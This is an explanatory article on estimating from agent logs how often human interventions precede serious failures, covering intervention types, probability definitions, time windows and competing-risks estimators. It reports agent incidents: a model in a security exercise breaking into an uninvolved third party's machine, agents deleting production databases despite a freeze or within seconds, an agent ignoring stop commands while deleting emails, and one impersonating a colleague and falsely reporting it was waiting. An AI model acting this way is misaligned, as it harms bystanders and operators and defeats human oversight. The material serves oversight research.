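# Estimating how often human interventions precede serious failures in deployed AI agents

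## What logs of deployed agents record about interventions and failures

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools or machinery instead of only producing text or images. Examples include a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands, and an automated vehicle. The people who operate an agent can usually intervene by refusing an action, stopping the agent while it works, or finishing the job themselves. An agent can also do serious harm, such as deleting a company's data or hitting a pedestrian. The natural source for estimating how often interventions precede such harm is the log, the time-stamped record that software writes as the agent works.

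Here, an intervention is an act by a person that stops, blocks, corrects or replaces what the agent is doing. A serious failure is a harmful outcome above a severity threshold that the analyst fixed before examining the data. Even with these definitions, logs leave much unclear, including whether a given line shows an intervention, so two careful people can count the same log and differ by a factor of ten.

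### One run of a coding agent

The log below is invented. A company has asked a coding agent to remove duplicate customer records from a test copy of its database.

| Time | Line | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | 1 | Run starts | Request: remove duplicate records from the test copy |
| 14:02:31 | 2 | Action | Agent reads the database layout; a standing rule allows it |
| 14:04:05 | 3 | Refusal | Agent proposes to delete 212 records; user rejects the proposal |
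| 14:06:12 | 4 | Action | Agent runs a comparison script; user approves |
| 14:09:40 | 5 | Interruption | User aborts the script before it finishes |
| 14:10:02 | 6 | Action | Agent runs a changed script; existing permissions allow it |
| 14:11:27 | 7 | Effect | The script deletes 3,900 records from the live database |
| 14:12:55 | 8 | Takeover | User disconnects the agent and restores the records from a backup |
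| 14:31:20 | 9 | Run ends | |

Real logs look much like this, with less narrative. According to the monitoring documentation that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes for its agents, each permission decision is logged with a timestamp, a sequence number that orders events within a session, the tool's name, the decision (accept or reject) and its source. For its Cowork agent, Anthropic also attaches a shared identifier to every event that follows from one user request, so an analyst can reconstruct everything the agent did in response. An agent's own log is least likely to contain line 7. The analyst may have to get that information from the database, or from customers who notice their accounts are missing.

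The table shows one run, meaning one continuous execution of an agent on a task, from its start to its recorded end. Calculating any rate of events requires dividing by exposure, the amount of agent activity in which those events could have occurred. Exposure in this log could be measured as one run, three executed actions, or 10 minutes and 45 seconds of active time. The log's full 29 minutes would be too long, because the agent was disconnected after 14:12:55 and could neither fail nor provoke an intervention.

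An agent's run can be long when measured in actions but very short when measured in changes that could hurt anyone. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The log covers 22 minutes and has 201 events, 98 of them agent actions, but it shows only two changes to anything outside the agent, the renamed account and the misdirected message. Wang and colleagues also point out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Exposure measured in steps therefore depends partly on the agent's own errors, and an agent that makes many errors can have a misleadingly low failure rate per step.

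### Kinds of stop

When a person refuses an approval request, the proposed action never starts (line 3), whereas an interruption comes while the agent is already working (line 5), so part of the action may have gone through. The permission events that Anthropic documents record these separately, with one source value for a user's rejection and another for a user's abort.

In a takeover, the person goes on to perform the task (line 8). Reports on automated vehicles call this a disengagement. Software logs seldom label it, but an analyst can often infer it from who acts next. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people who share web tasks with an agent, measures the handback rate, which is the share of interventions where the agent takes at least one action after the person has finished. The interruption in line 5 counts as a handback because the agent resumed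 work 22 seconds later, but the takeover in line 8 does not. The study also divides the number of human steps by the number of agent steps. This helps distinguish a single corrective click from an hour of manual work, which a simple count of interventions would treat the same.

Some stops involve no person, such as when a permission rule blocks a command, a spending limit runs out, or a program crashes. By the definition above, these automatic stops are not interventions, and an analyst studying human judgment has to exclude them. Other cases are harder to classify. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a group of agents translated six programs and raised 125 problems for the user's attention. Another agent, acting on the user's behalf, settled 96 of them and passed the other 29 to the user. Three of those 29 were timeouts or token limits that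 a restart fixed. The count left out four other quick fixes, such as restarting an agent that hung, because they took only seconds. The number of interventions could reasonably be counted as 29, 26 without the three restarts, 33 with the four quick fixes, or 125 if an agent acting for the user can intervene.

Finally, an agent can stop on its own to ask a question or report that the task cannot be done. This is not an intervention either, although one often follows. If the agent asks which database to use and the user replies that the agent has been working on the wrong one, the log should record a stop by the agent and then a correction by the user. If the log stores both as one event, readers cannot tell whether the agent or the user noticed the problem.

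### What counts as a serious failure

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish faults, errors and failures. Wang and colleagues define a fault as a candidate cause, an error as a deviation in the system's state, and a failure as a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. Many errors never lead to a failure. *When to Intervene?* (2026) collected 1,403 error events from 1,259 recorded traces of agents that browsed the web and edited documents and spreadsheets. The agent recovered by itself in 725 cases, a little over half, and in 172 of those there was no observable point at which it recognised the error. Counting every error as a failure would therefore have roughly doubled the number of cases that needed help, without showing how many were serious.

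Severity needs its own rule, set before anyone looks at the interventions. In the invented log, 3,900 live customer records were deleted and then restored from a backup. If a serious failure means "any deletion of live customer data", the run contains one, with two interventions before it. If it means "permanent loss of customer data", the run contains none. Both thresholds are reasonable, but someone who has already seen the two interventions can choose, even without bad intent, the one that makes interventions look more like warnings. Because serious failures are rare, reclassifying a single run can change the result a great deal.

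In a September 2026 report, Anthropic used a looser severity threshold, based on comparison with known cases. The company had found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, and it then searched about 481 million transcripts for more. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of "similar or worse severity". Anthropic rightly set the threshold before the wider search, but a comparison with known cases is harder for an outsider to repeat than a written rule. The result also doesn't show how many milder cases there were.

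A general score for how well a run went is a poor substitute for a severity rule. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) assembled a public collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions and had a language model rate the success of each from 0 to 100. When they read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, one of the most common patterns was a user interruption that ended the session before the agent could deliver anything. Anyone who counted low ratings as failures would find that interventions precede failures very often, because the interventions had produced the low ratings.

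### How often people interrupt

The main source of large-scale figures is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish, and from Anthropic's public API, through which customers' own software uses Claude models. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API, each a single request by the model to use a tool.

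Interruptions of Claude Code are measured per turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, but Anthropic's main explanation is that they oversee Claude differently. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, and someone who checks every action in advance rarely needs to interrupt. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. If so, part of the rise in interruptions comes from users interrupting Claude instead of approving each action in advance. The interruption rates don't include refused approvals, so they don't show how often users refused an action.

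A rate per turn also can't be used as a rate per session. If interruptions of different turns were independent, a 20-turn session would have a 64% chance of at least one interruption at the lower rate and an 85% chance at the higher. Interruptions surely cluster, so the true figures will differ, but interruptions are common in long sessions. The trend can also depend on the unit and on which users are measured. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

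As for why people interrupt, Anthropic had Claude group the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

| Reason for the interruption | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to proceed alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
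| To change the requirements mid-task | 5% |

Danger is not listed as a separate reason, though "corrections" may include some dangerous cases. The third and fourth rows describe people who continue the work themselves, which is close to a takeover, but nothing in those rows suggests that the agent was about to do harm. An analyst using interventions as a warning sign of failures would have to separate out these cases and trust a language model's inferences about motives that users mostly never stated.

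A more basic limitation of the API data is that Anthropic cannot reliably join independent requests into sessions. It sees the individual requests that a customer's software sends, but little of how that software is built. It could therefore classify single actions, but it could not put two events from the same run in order. It judged that 73% of the tool calls had a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, though its checks found that Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none. An irreversible action may have come a minute after someone objected to an earlier step, or the objection may have been in a different customer's system. For estimating how often interventions precede failures, a few thousand complete runs would be more useful than a million unconnected tool calls.

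Baumann and colleagues provide such complete runs from outside Anthropic, using logs that open-source developers chose to publish. Users in their data interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers. After roughly 46% of prompts, users pushed back once the agent had finished its turn, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something did not work. Counting these responses as well as interruptions raises the rate about tenfold, to 50.2%. A correction sent while the agent is working is clearly an intervention, but analysts have to decide, and state, whether the same correction counts when it is sent just after the agent finishes. The two studies also differ on how often the agent stops itself. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns in the *SWE-chat* data, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic found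 that on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted. The tasks and users differ between the studies, and the rules for recognising a question may differ too.

### What a usable record would contain

Coding agents are the best-documented case. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 to see how much of the information needed for an estimate is recorded in the wider literature. In each incident, an agent acted, or tried to act, outside the scope its operator had allowed. The evaluations are multi-step tests of related behaviour.

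The evaluations counted an agent's attempts in 17 different units, from tool calls to minutes of clock time, and 53 of them lacked the unit and budget needed to compute exposure within a run. Seventy-nine did not distinguish running out of budget from failing. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent deletes live data in 5 and reaches its step limit in 20. A record that merges the two shows 25 failures, although 20 of those runs harmed nobody. They are censored, meaning that observation ended before any serious failure occurred, and we do not know whether one would have occurred after the limit.

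Only 23 evaluations distinguished attempts that a barrier blocked from attempts that took effect. Only 26 released step-by-step records of their runs, and six of those released them only in part. Bouke's model estimates the chance of each possible ending at each attempt, and no evaluation recorded everything the model requires. A study of 840 runs came closest. It properly logged blocked attempts and exhausted budgets but did not record whether the agent had stopped by itself.

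Some of these counts are uncertain. When an evaluation didn't mention a distinction, Bouke recorded it as absent, so the 79 include evaluations that may have kept the information without publishing it. A second reader coded 30 of the evaluations blind and agreed with the first reader on the unit of attempt in only half of them. A later pass settled many of the disagreements, but 52 of the evaluations still rest on a single reading. Counting every doubtful case the other way changes several totals by about ten but doesn't change the overall finding. A more important limitation for studying deployed agents is that only one of the 22 incidents happened in deployment. The rest come from tests, training and internal trials.

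From the gaps Bouke derives a minimum record, with one row for each attempt in each run.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | The run, scenario, model and agent, and any group of runs that share a task |
| Feasibility | Whether the agent could complete the task within its permitted scope |
| Budget | The number of attempts allowed, and whether the agent knows it |
| Attempt number | Position in the run, in a unit fixed beforehand |
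| Event | Approved completion, safe stop, blocked out-of-scope attempt, out-of-scope effect, termination by a monitor, continuation, or another ending |
| Effect | Whether an out-of-scope attempt actually succeeded |
| Stop attempted | Whether the agent tried to stop or escalate, and whether the software obeyed |
| Monitor | Absent, only observing, or ending the run |
| Aftermath | Any detection, recovery or stop that followed an out-of-scope effect |
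| Ending | How the run ended, or that it reached its budget first |
| Source | Where to find the raw log |

Most of this carries over to the study of interventions, but the record serves a different purpose. It has no field for who stopped the agent or how, so a worried user and an automatic filter would both appear as a monitor, and a takeover would look the same as an abort. It also doesn't grade severity, so reading a forbidden file and wiping a server are both recorded as out-of-scope effects. A log for studying interventions needs columns for the kind of intervention, the time when control returned to the agent, if it did, and the harm.

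### An abort command that did not work

The field for attempted stops is there because of cases like one of Anthropic's four incidents. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a security exercise that required it to extract secret information from a target machine. It accidentally gave the target a network address that another machine already used, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model recognised this and issued a command to abort, but the command failed because the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its commands, was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it looked for other routes, reached the open internet, which the exercise should have closed off, and broke into an uninvolved third party's machine. There it gained administrator access, collected more credentials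 and read one person's private information.

No person acted, so there was no intervention. Bouke does not count an agent's attempt to stop as a stop event if the harness does not honour it, which must be right for marking the end of a run. The agent remained active after the first abort command and the break-in came later, so a log that ended the run at that command would have excluded the serious failure. Leaving out the attempts would be worse, because the first is the kind of event that someone looking for early warnings hopes to find. Recording each attempt and its outcome in separate fields avoids both problems.

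The same problem arises when a human tries to stop the agent. Suppose the user in the invented log had pressed abort at 14:09:40 and the script had kept running. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in their framework for human oversight, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, hold that people can intervene only if they understand that action is necessary and have enough control to carry it out. On that view, the user could not intervene. But their list of interventions also includes flagging a case and escalating a decision, neither of which halts anything by itself. A sensible log would record both when an intervention was requested and when it took effect, with the second time left blank if nothing happened. Researchers should then count all requests when studying whether people notice trouble before a serious failure, but only the requests that worked when studying whether stopping the agent prevents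 harm.

The Opus 4.6 run ended when the model used up its token budget. An evaluation that counts exhausted budgets as failures would have correctly recorded the run as a failure, but because of the budget rather than the break-in. An evaluation that treats an exhausted budget as censoring would have recorded no failure up to that point, unless someone had logged the break-in separately.

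## Four probabilities that the phrase "an intervention precedes a failure" can mean

Suppose a company has complete logs of its agents, and its head of safety asks how often an intervention precedes a serious failure. An analyst could truthfully answer 5%, 30% or 0.24% from the same log. The right answer could also be 60%, but the analyst couldn't find that by counting events in the log. The question doesn't specify what to divide by, or whether "precedes" means only that the intervention came earlier or also that it made a difference.

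These percentages come from an invented log of 100,000 runs. People intervened once in each of 5,000 runs, and 40 runs had a serious failure.

| What happened in the run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Intervention, no serious failure | 4,985 |
| Intervention, then serious failure | 12 |
| Serious failure, then intervention | 3 |
| Serious failure, no intervention | 25 |
| Neither | 94,975 |

### Intervention-first probability

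The intervention-first probability is the probability that, within a stated span, an intervention occurs and no serious failure has occurred before it. If the span is a single run, 4,997 of the 100,000 runs qualify, or 5.0%. Of these, 4,985 had an intervention and no failure, and 12 had an intervention followed by a failure. The three runs in which the failure came before the intervention don't qualify.

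A company needs this figure to plan its supervision. If it expects 20,000 similar runs next month, someone will probably step in before any serious failure in about 1,000 of them. The figure is a poor measure of safety, though, because it rises when users lose patience with a slow agent and step in more often, even if the agent is no more dangerous.

### Looking back from failures and forward from interventions

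The prior-intervention share is the share of serious failures that had an intervention earlier in the same run or window. Here it is 12 of 40, or 30%. The post-intervention failure rate is the share of interventions that a serious failure follows in the same run or window, which is 12 of 5,000, or 0.24%. Both use the same 12 runs. If B is the number of those runs, F the number of serious failures and I the number of interventions, then:

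- prior-intervention share = B / F
- post-intervention failure rate = B / I

The share is therefore I / F times the rate, and in this log I / F is 125. A listener who hears "30% of the time, an intervention comes before a failure" could easily think that 30% of interventions are followed by a failure.

Suppose the company is considering a rule that pauses an agent after any intervention until an engineer has reviewed the run. The prior-intervention share limits the rule to preventing at most 12 of the 40 failures. The post-intervention failure rate determines how much reviewing that would take. Engineers would do 5,000 reviews to catch 12 failures, or about 417 reviews per failure, which is roughly 70 hours of work at ten minutes a review. That is little work to prevent the permanent loss of a customer database, but a lot to prevent a failure that someone could fix in an hour by restoring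 a backup.

Both figures need a baseline. If interventions were unrelated to failures, only about 5% of failures would occur in runs with an intervention, and some of those interventions would come too late to count, so 30% is high. If users intervened in 80% of runs, as they may in long coding sessions, 30% would be surprisingly low. For the rate, the baseline is runs without an intervention, which had a serious failure in 25 of 95,000 cases, or 0.026%. A serious failure was therefore about nine times as likely to follow an intervention as to occur in a run without one. This doesn't show that interventions cause failures, since people tend to intervene when something is already going wrong.

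### Averted share

The averted share is the number of serious failures that interventions prevented, divided by the number that would have happened without interventions. Suppose 60 of the interventions in the log each prevented one serious failure and none caused one. Without interventions there would have been 100 failures (the 40 that happened plus the 60 prevented), so the averted share is 60%.

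The 60 runs are among the 4,985 with an intervention and no failure, but nothing in the table distinguishes them from runs in which a user stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong. From the log alone, the averted share could be anywhere from zero, if none of those 4,985 interventions prevented a failure, to 4,985 of 5,025 (just over 99%), if all of them did. Narrowing that range requires an experiment or further assumptions about what the agent would have done without the intervention.

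The condition that no intervention caused a failure also matters. A user who aborts a database update halfway through can leave the data in a worse state than if the update had finished or never started. If interventions caused 5 of the 12 failures that followed them, there would have been 95 failures without interventions. The averted share would rise slightly to 63%, but the net reduction in failures would fall from 60 to 55. An averted share should therefore come with an estimate of the failures that interventions caused.

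A company needs the averted share when deciding whether to keep human supervision at all. A manager who sees only the 0.24% might conclude that interventions are nearly always unnecessary and let the agents run unattended, and serious failures would then rise from 40 to 100. The figures the company can count also shrink as supervision improves. If the users' interventions had also prevented the 12 failures that followed them, the prior-intervention share and the post-intervention failure rate would both be zero, while the averted share would be 72%.

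### Cases that the definitions don't settle by themselves

A user rejects a risky deletion on Monday. On Tuesday, in a new run, the agent proposes the same deletion and a colleague approves it. An analyst who looks only within runs will record an intervention with no later failure and a failure with no prior intervention, although anyone who read both logs would connect them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 published incidents, describes a real case that raises a similar problem. A company's founder had explicitly told a Replit coding agent to freeze all changes, and the agent deleted the company's production database anyway. If the founder had imposed the freeze in an earlier session to stop something the agent was doing, it would be an intervention that a count by run would miss. If the freeze was part of the original instructions, it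 would not be an intervention. An analyst can catch cases like Monday's by linking runs that share a task or a database, as long as the linking rule is set before anyone knows which runs failed.

When a run contains several interventions, how to count them depends on the probability being estimated. In the invented coding log above, the user refused one action and interrupted another before the agent deleted the live records, then took over afterwards. Only the refusal matters for the intervention-first probability, because it came first. The prior-intervention share counts the failure once. The post-intervention failure rate is a share of interventions, so it counts the refusal and the interruption separately, each as an intervention followed by a failure.

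The post-intervention failure rate can change considerably depending on whether the analyst counts interventions or runs. Suppose each of the 12 runs in which a failure followed an intervention had contained three interventions before the failure instead of one. The prior-intervention share would still be 30%, but the post-intervention failure rate would be 36 of 5,024 interventions, or 0.72%. Counting runs with at least one intervention would still give 0.24%. Both calculations are legitimate, but readers need to know which one a report uses.

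Sometimes a person intervenes after the harm has begun but before anyone has noticed it. Suppose an agent starts deleting live records at 14:11, the user interrupts it at 14:13 because it seems slow, and the first customer complains at 16:00. An analyst who dated the failure from the complaint would wrongly count the interruption as a prior intervention. If the same mistake affected all three runs in the table where the failure came first, the prior-intervention share would rise from 30% to 37.5%. The log should therefore record both when the harm crossed the severity threshold and when somebody discovered it.

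That moment can be hard to pinpoint when harm accumulates. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also describe an alignment director at Meta who watched an agent running on OpenClaw, a personal-assistant program, start deleting her email inbox in bulk. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they didn't work, and more than 200 emails were permanently lost before she reached her computer and ended the process. Her commands came after the failure if losing any email counts as serious, but some may have come before it if the threshold is 100 emails. Ending the process may also have saved the rest of her inbox, but none of the four measures would reflect that, because they count whether a serious failure happened and ignore how much worse it could have been.

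### Time windows

So far, the window has mostly been a single run. If the 12 interventions preceded their failures by anything from a few seconds to several hours, shorter windows give lower figures.

| Window | Failures with a prior intervention | Prior-intervention share | Post-intervention failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 4 of 40 | 10% | 0.08% |
| One hour | 9 of 40 | 22.5% | 0.18% |
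| Whole run | 12 of 40 | 30% | 0.24% |

Extending the window beyond the run usually raises the share further, even if the interventions are unrelated to the failures. If a user starts ten runs a week and intervenes in a random 5% of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten runs before a failure contained an intervention. With fifty runs a week, the chance is 92%. A report that "most failures had an intervention in the preceding week" may therefore show only that users started many runs. A simple check is to apply the same window to randomly chosen moments without a failure and see how often it contains an intervention.

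The intervention-first probability grows with the span for the same reason, from 5% for one run to about 40% for ten. The averted share can fall as the span grows, because an interruption that delays a deletion until the next morning prevents a failure in that run but not in that week.

The sensible window depends on how quickly an agent can do harm, which on the road is a matter of seconds. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) studied 144 automated vehicles on test in California and found that drivers took control an average of 0.85 seconds after an alert. A one-minute window would probably cover most of what matters there if the timestamps are right, but one recorded reaction time was nearly four hours, which the researchers suspected was an error.

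Software agents can cause harm just as fast. In one of the incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's production database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. But the harm can also come much later. An agent from Lovable, which makes a tool for building web applications, wrote a login check that blocked authorised users and admitted everyone else. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. If a developer had corrected the agent while it was writing that code, a one-hour window before the exposure would not have included the correction. A company that uses agents for both kinds of work may need a different window for each.

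### When crashes divided by disengagements looks like a probability

California requires companies that test automated vehicles on public roads to report disengagements and crashes to its Department of Motor Vehicles. Either the vehicle or the driver can start a disengagement, or takeover. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021), Banerjee and colleagues found from these reports that 23% of crashes involved a disengagement and that 0.8% of disengagements led to a crash. The first figure looks like a prior-intervention share and the second like a post-intervention failure rate, both from the same data.

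A post-intervention failure rate of 0.8% and a prior-intervention share of 23% can't both be right for data with 42 crashes and 5,328 disengagements. If 0.8% of the disengagements had led to a crash, those disengagements would account for all 42 crashes, and the share would be 100%. If the share was 23%, about ten crashes followed a disengagement, and the rate was about 0.2%.

According to the original paper, the 0.8% is 42 accidents divided by 5,328 disengagements, with the two counts taken from separate databases. Banerjee and colleagues describe it accurately in one place as one accident for every 127 disengagements, but their introduction gives the number of disengagements and adds "42 of which led to accidents", which invites the misreading. At least one of the 42 accidents can't have been among the disengagements they counted, because Uber reported it and their data contain no disengagements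 from Uber. The 23% appears neither in the paper nor in their slides, which also give disengagements and accidents as separate counts.

Dividing all failures by all interventions gives the post-intervention failure rate only if each failure followed a different intervention. In the invented log, this gives 40 of 5,000, which also happens to be 0.8%, more than three times the true rate of 0.24%.

*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) makes it possible to calculate both figures for real vehicles. It lists 26 crashes and records whether each vehicle was driving itself. In six of them, the driver had manually disengaged the system before the collision. The prior-intervention share is therefore 6 of 26, or 23%, which may be the source of the figure credited to Banerjee and colleagues. The disengagement database held 5,326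 entries. Dividing all 26 crashes by that total gives 0.49%, while dividing only the six gives 0.11%.

In four of the 26 crashes, a person was already driving in manual mode, so those crashes arguably don't belong in the calculation. Leaving them out raises the share with a disengagement to 6 of 22, or 27%. Song and colleagues excluded such crashes from their larger collection and found a disengagement in 41 of the remaining 168, or 24%. They also found that some disengagements described in crash reports were missing from the disengagement reports, so some of the six disengagements may not be among the 5,326 reported. Most of these crashes were minor, with no serious injuries in the data that Banerjee and colleagues studied, so many would fall below a strict threshold for a serious failure.

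Song and colleagues also report that a disengagement had a 68% probability of leading to an immediate collision. They divided the number of times a collision came directly after a disengagement by the number of disengagements. This would be a post-intervention failure rate if they had counted disengagements in all driving, but they counted only those in crash reports, so all 41 ended in a crash. The 68% is only the share of those 41 in which nothing else happened between the disengagement and the collision.

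The crude ratio is also misleading for comparing companies. Banerjee and colleagues found one crash for every 18 disengagements at Waymo, Google's automated-vehicle company, and one for every 572 at the car-parts maker Delphi. If these ratios were probabilities, a disengagement at Waymo would be about thirty times as dangerous as one at Delphi. But Waymo had the lowest crash rate per mile of the four manufacturers for which the researchers calculated one. Its ratio of crashes to disengagements was high because it also had very few disengagements per mile.

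The ratio also varies widely between studies. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites one accident for every 178 disengagements. Song, Chitturi and Noyce describe the same figure as disengagements that "led to a crash". *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* cites another California study with 124 crashes and 159,840 disengagements, or 0.08%, a tenth of the figure from Banerjee and colleagues. Automated driving may have become safer, or companies may have reported many more harmless disengagements, but we can't tell which from the ratio.

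Correctly matching a crash to an earlier intervention does not show that the intervention caused it. In one case that Banerjee and colleagues describe, a Waymo vehicle had decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution and had few options other than to brake, and a car changing lanes behind hit the vehicle. The takeover preceded the crash, so the case counts towards both the prior-intervention share and the post-intervention failure rate. Whether it also counts as a failure caused by an intervention depends on what the vehicle would have done without the takeover. If it would have hit the pedestrian, the driver may have replaced a severe crash with a minor one.

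### Why some failures have no useful intervention before them

The prior-intervention share also does not show why some failures had no intervention before them. Users may not have noticed a problem, or may have noticed it too late. Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public repositories into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and AI systems, three of which concern people's chances of stopping a failure. They also separated incidents in which a user was involved at every step from "high autonomy" incidents, in which the system took the lead.

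| Breakdown | All 695 incidents | 242 high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 (22%) | 38 (16%) |
| The failure was visible, but there was no meaningful chance to stop it in time | 60 (9%) | 54 (22%) |
| Someone tried to stop, override or hand over, and it didn't work | 42 (6%) | 17 (7%) |

One incident can involve several breakdowns, so the rows can't be added together. The right-hand column is more relevant to agents, because many of the other incidents involve chatbots that only produced text.

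Reading the last row as a prior-intervention share of 6% or 7% would be a mistake, because some of those attempts came after the harm had begun, as with the deleted inbox. The row would also leave out a user who blocked one action and then approved a worse one. Calculating the share requires knowing when people last intervened and when the harm occurred, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that neither repository records how many actions separated the last human input from the harm.

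The selection of incidents also limits these figures. The researchers excluded 52 candidates because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, so an intervention that worked completely would not appear in their data. The data therefore can't be used to estimate the intervention-first probability, the post-intervention failure rate or the averted share. The researchers also warn that published cases may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and that their counts don't show how common each breakdown is in deployment. Errors that nobody notices can't become published incidents, so the 152 probably understates their share of all failures. Journalists are more likely to hear about an agent that ignored repeated commands to stop, which may inflate the 42.

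The categories are still useful to a company that wants to know why 25 of its 40 failures had no intervention. If users had time to notice the errors but missed them, better monitoring might help. If the agent finished in nine seconds, closer monitoring would have made little difference, and the company would need to require approval before the agent could delete anything.

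## Estimating which event comes first

In the invented log of 100,000 runs, the analyst could find the intervention-first probability by counting, because the log recorded every run to its end. Real logs usually contain unfinished runs. Some agents are still working when the analyst copies the log, and others reach a step limit. Counting these as runs in which nothing happened underestimates how often every event happens. Leaving them out also biases the estimate, because long runs are the most likely to be unfinished, so events that tend to come late are undercounted.

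Statisticians handle this problem with methods for competing risks, which are events that can each end a period of observation. For an agent, these events are completion, intervention and serious failure, and the analyst follows each run only until the first of them happens. An agent that finishes at step 12 can't fail at step 13. If a user refuses an action at step 12, the agent may carry on, but a later failure would not be the first event.

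*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies the method to language models answering maths questions, where a correct answer competes with an incorrect one. In one example, Qwen3-8B, a small model, made three attempts to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. The first gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens (the word fragments in which models write). The second gave 353 after 3,032 tokens, and the third was still calculating when it reached the limit of 4,096. The third attempt is censored, because it might have ended in a right or a wrong answer. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, only the correct attempt would have finished, and accuracy among finished answers would have been 100% instead of 50%. A short limit can also overstate the success rate of agents if their failures tend to come later than their completions.

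### Ten runs worked by hand

The calculation starts from the hazard, the probability that an event happens at the next step, given that the run has not yet ended. Each kind of event has its own. Let c, i and f be the hazards of completion, intervention and failure, with a subscript for the step. The probability that none of the three has happened by step t is

S(t) = (1 − c₁ − i₁ − f₁) × (1 − c₂ − i₂ − f₂) × … × (1 − cₜ − iₜ − fₜ)

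The cumulative incidence of failure is the probability that a failure comes first and happens by step K:

F(K) = f₁ × S(0) + f₂ × S(1) + … + f_K × S(K − 1), where S(0) = 1

Each term is the probability that a run reaches a given step without any event and then fails there. Replacing f with i gives the cumulative incidence of intervention, which is the probability that an intervention occurs within K steps and before any failure.

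The Aalen–Johansen estimator replaces each hazard at a given step with the number of logged runs that had that event at that step, divided by the number still under observation just before it. It needs no assumption about how the hazards change during a run. Here are ten invented runs, each limited to 50 steps.

| Run | Last step observed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Completion |
| 2 | 7 | Intervention |
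| 3 | 9 | Log ends, agent still working |
| 4 | 12 | Completion |
| 5 | 15 | Intervention |
| 6 | 15 | Completion |
| 7 | 20 | Log ends, agent still working |
| 8 | 24 | Serious failure |
| 9 | 30 | Completion |
| 10 | 50 | Step limit reached |

Only steps with an event change the estimate.

| Step | Runs under observation | Event | Added to that event's incidence | No event so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
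| 4 | 10 | Completion | 1 × 1/10 = 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 7 | 9 | Intervention | 0.900 × 1/9 = 0.100 | 0.800 |
| 12 | 7 | Completion | 0.800 × 1/7 = 0.114 | 0.686 |
| 15 | 6 | Intervention and completion | 0.686 × 1/6 = 0.114 each | 0.457 |
| 24 | 3 | Serious failure | 0.457 × 1/3 = 0.152 | 0.305 |
| 30 | 2 | Completion | 0.305 × 1/2 = 0.152 | 0.152 |

By step 50, the estimates are 48.1% for completion, 21.4% for intervention, 15.2% for failure and 15.2% for none of these. The failure estimate is above 10% because each run starts as a tenth of the total, and when a run drops out of the log, its share is divided equally among the runs still under observation. The share of run 3 is divided among seven runs and the share of run 7 among the last three, so run 8 counts for 15.2% of the total when it fails.

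The better-known Kaplan–Meier estimator handles only one kind of event. *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator* (2025) points out that it fits into this calculation if all the events are treated as one, which gives the last column of the table. The common mistake is to apply it to each event separately and treat the other endings as censoring. For the ten runs, this gives 68% for completion, 26% for intervention and 33% for failure, which add up to 127%.

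### Constant hazards

If the hazards stay the same throughout a run, the sum has a short form, which Bouke uses to model agents that act outside their permitted scope. With h as the total of all the hazards:

F(K) = (f / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Suppose that at each step the hazard is 0.02 for completion, 0.004 for intervention and 0.0001 for serious failure, for a total h of 0.0241. Within 50 steps, completion comes first in 58.5% of runs, intervention in 11.7% and serious failure in 0.29%, while the other 29.5% are still going. With no step limit, serious failure would come first in f / h of runs, or 0.41%.

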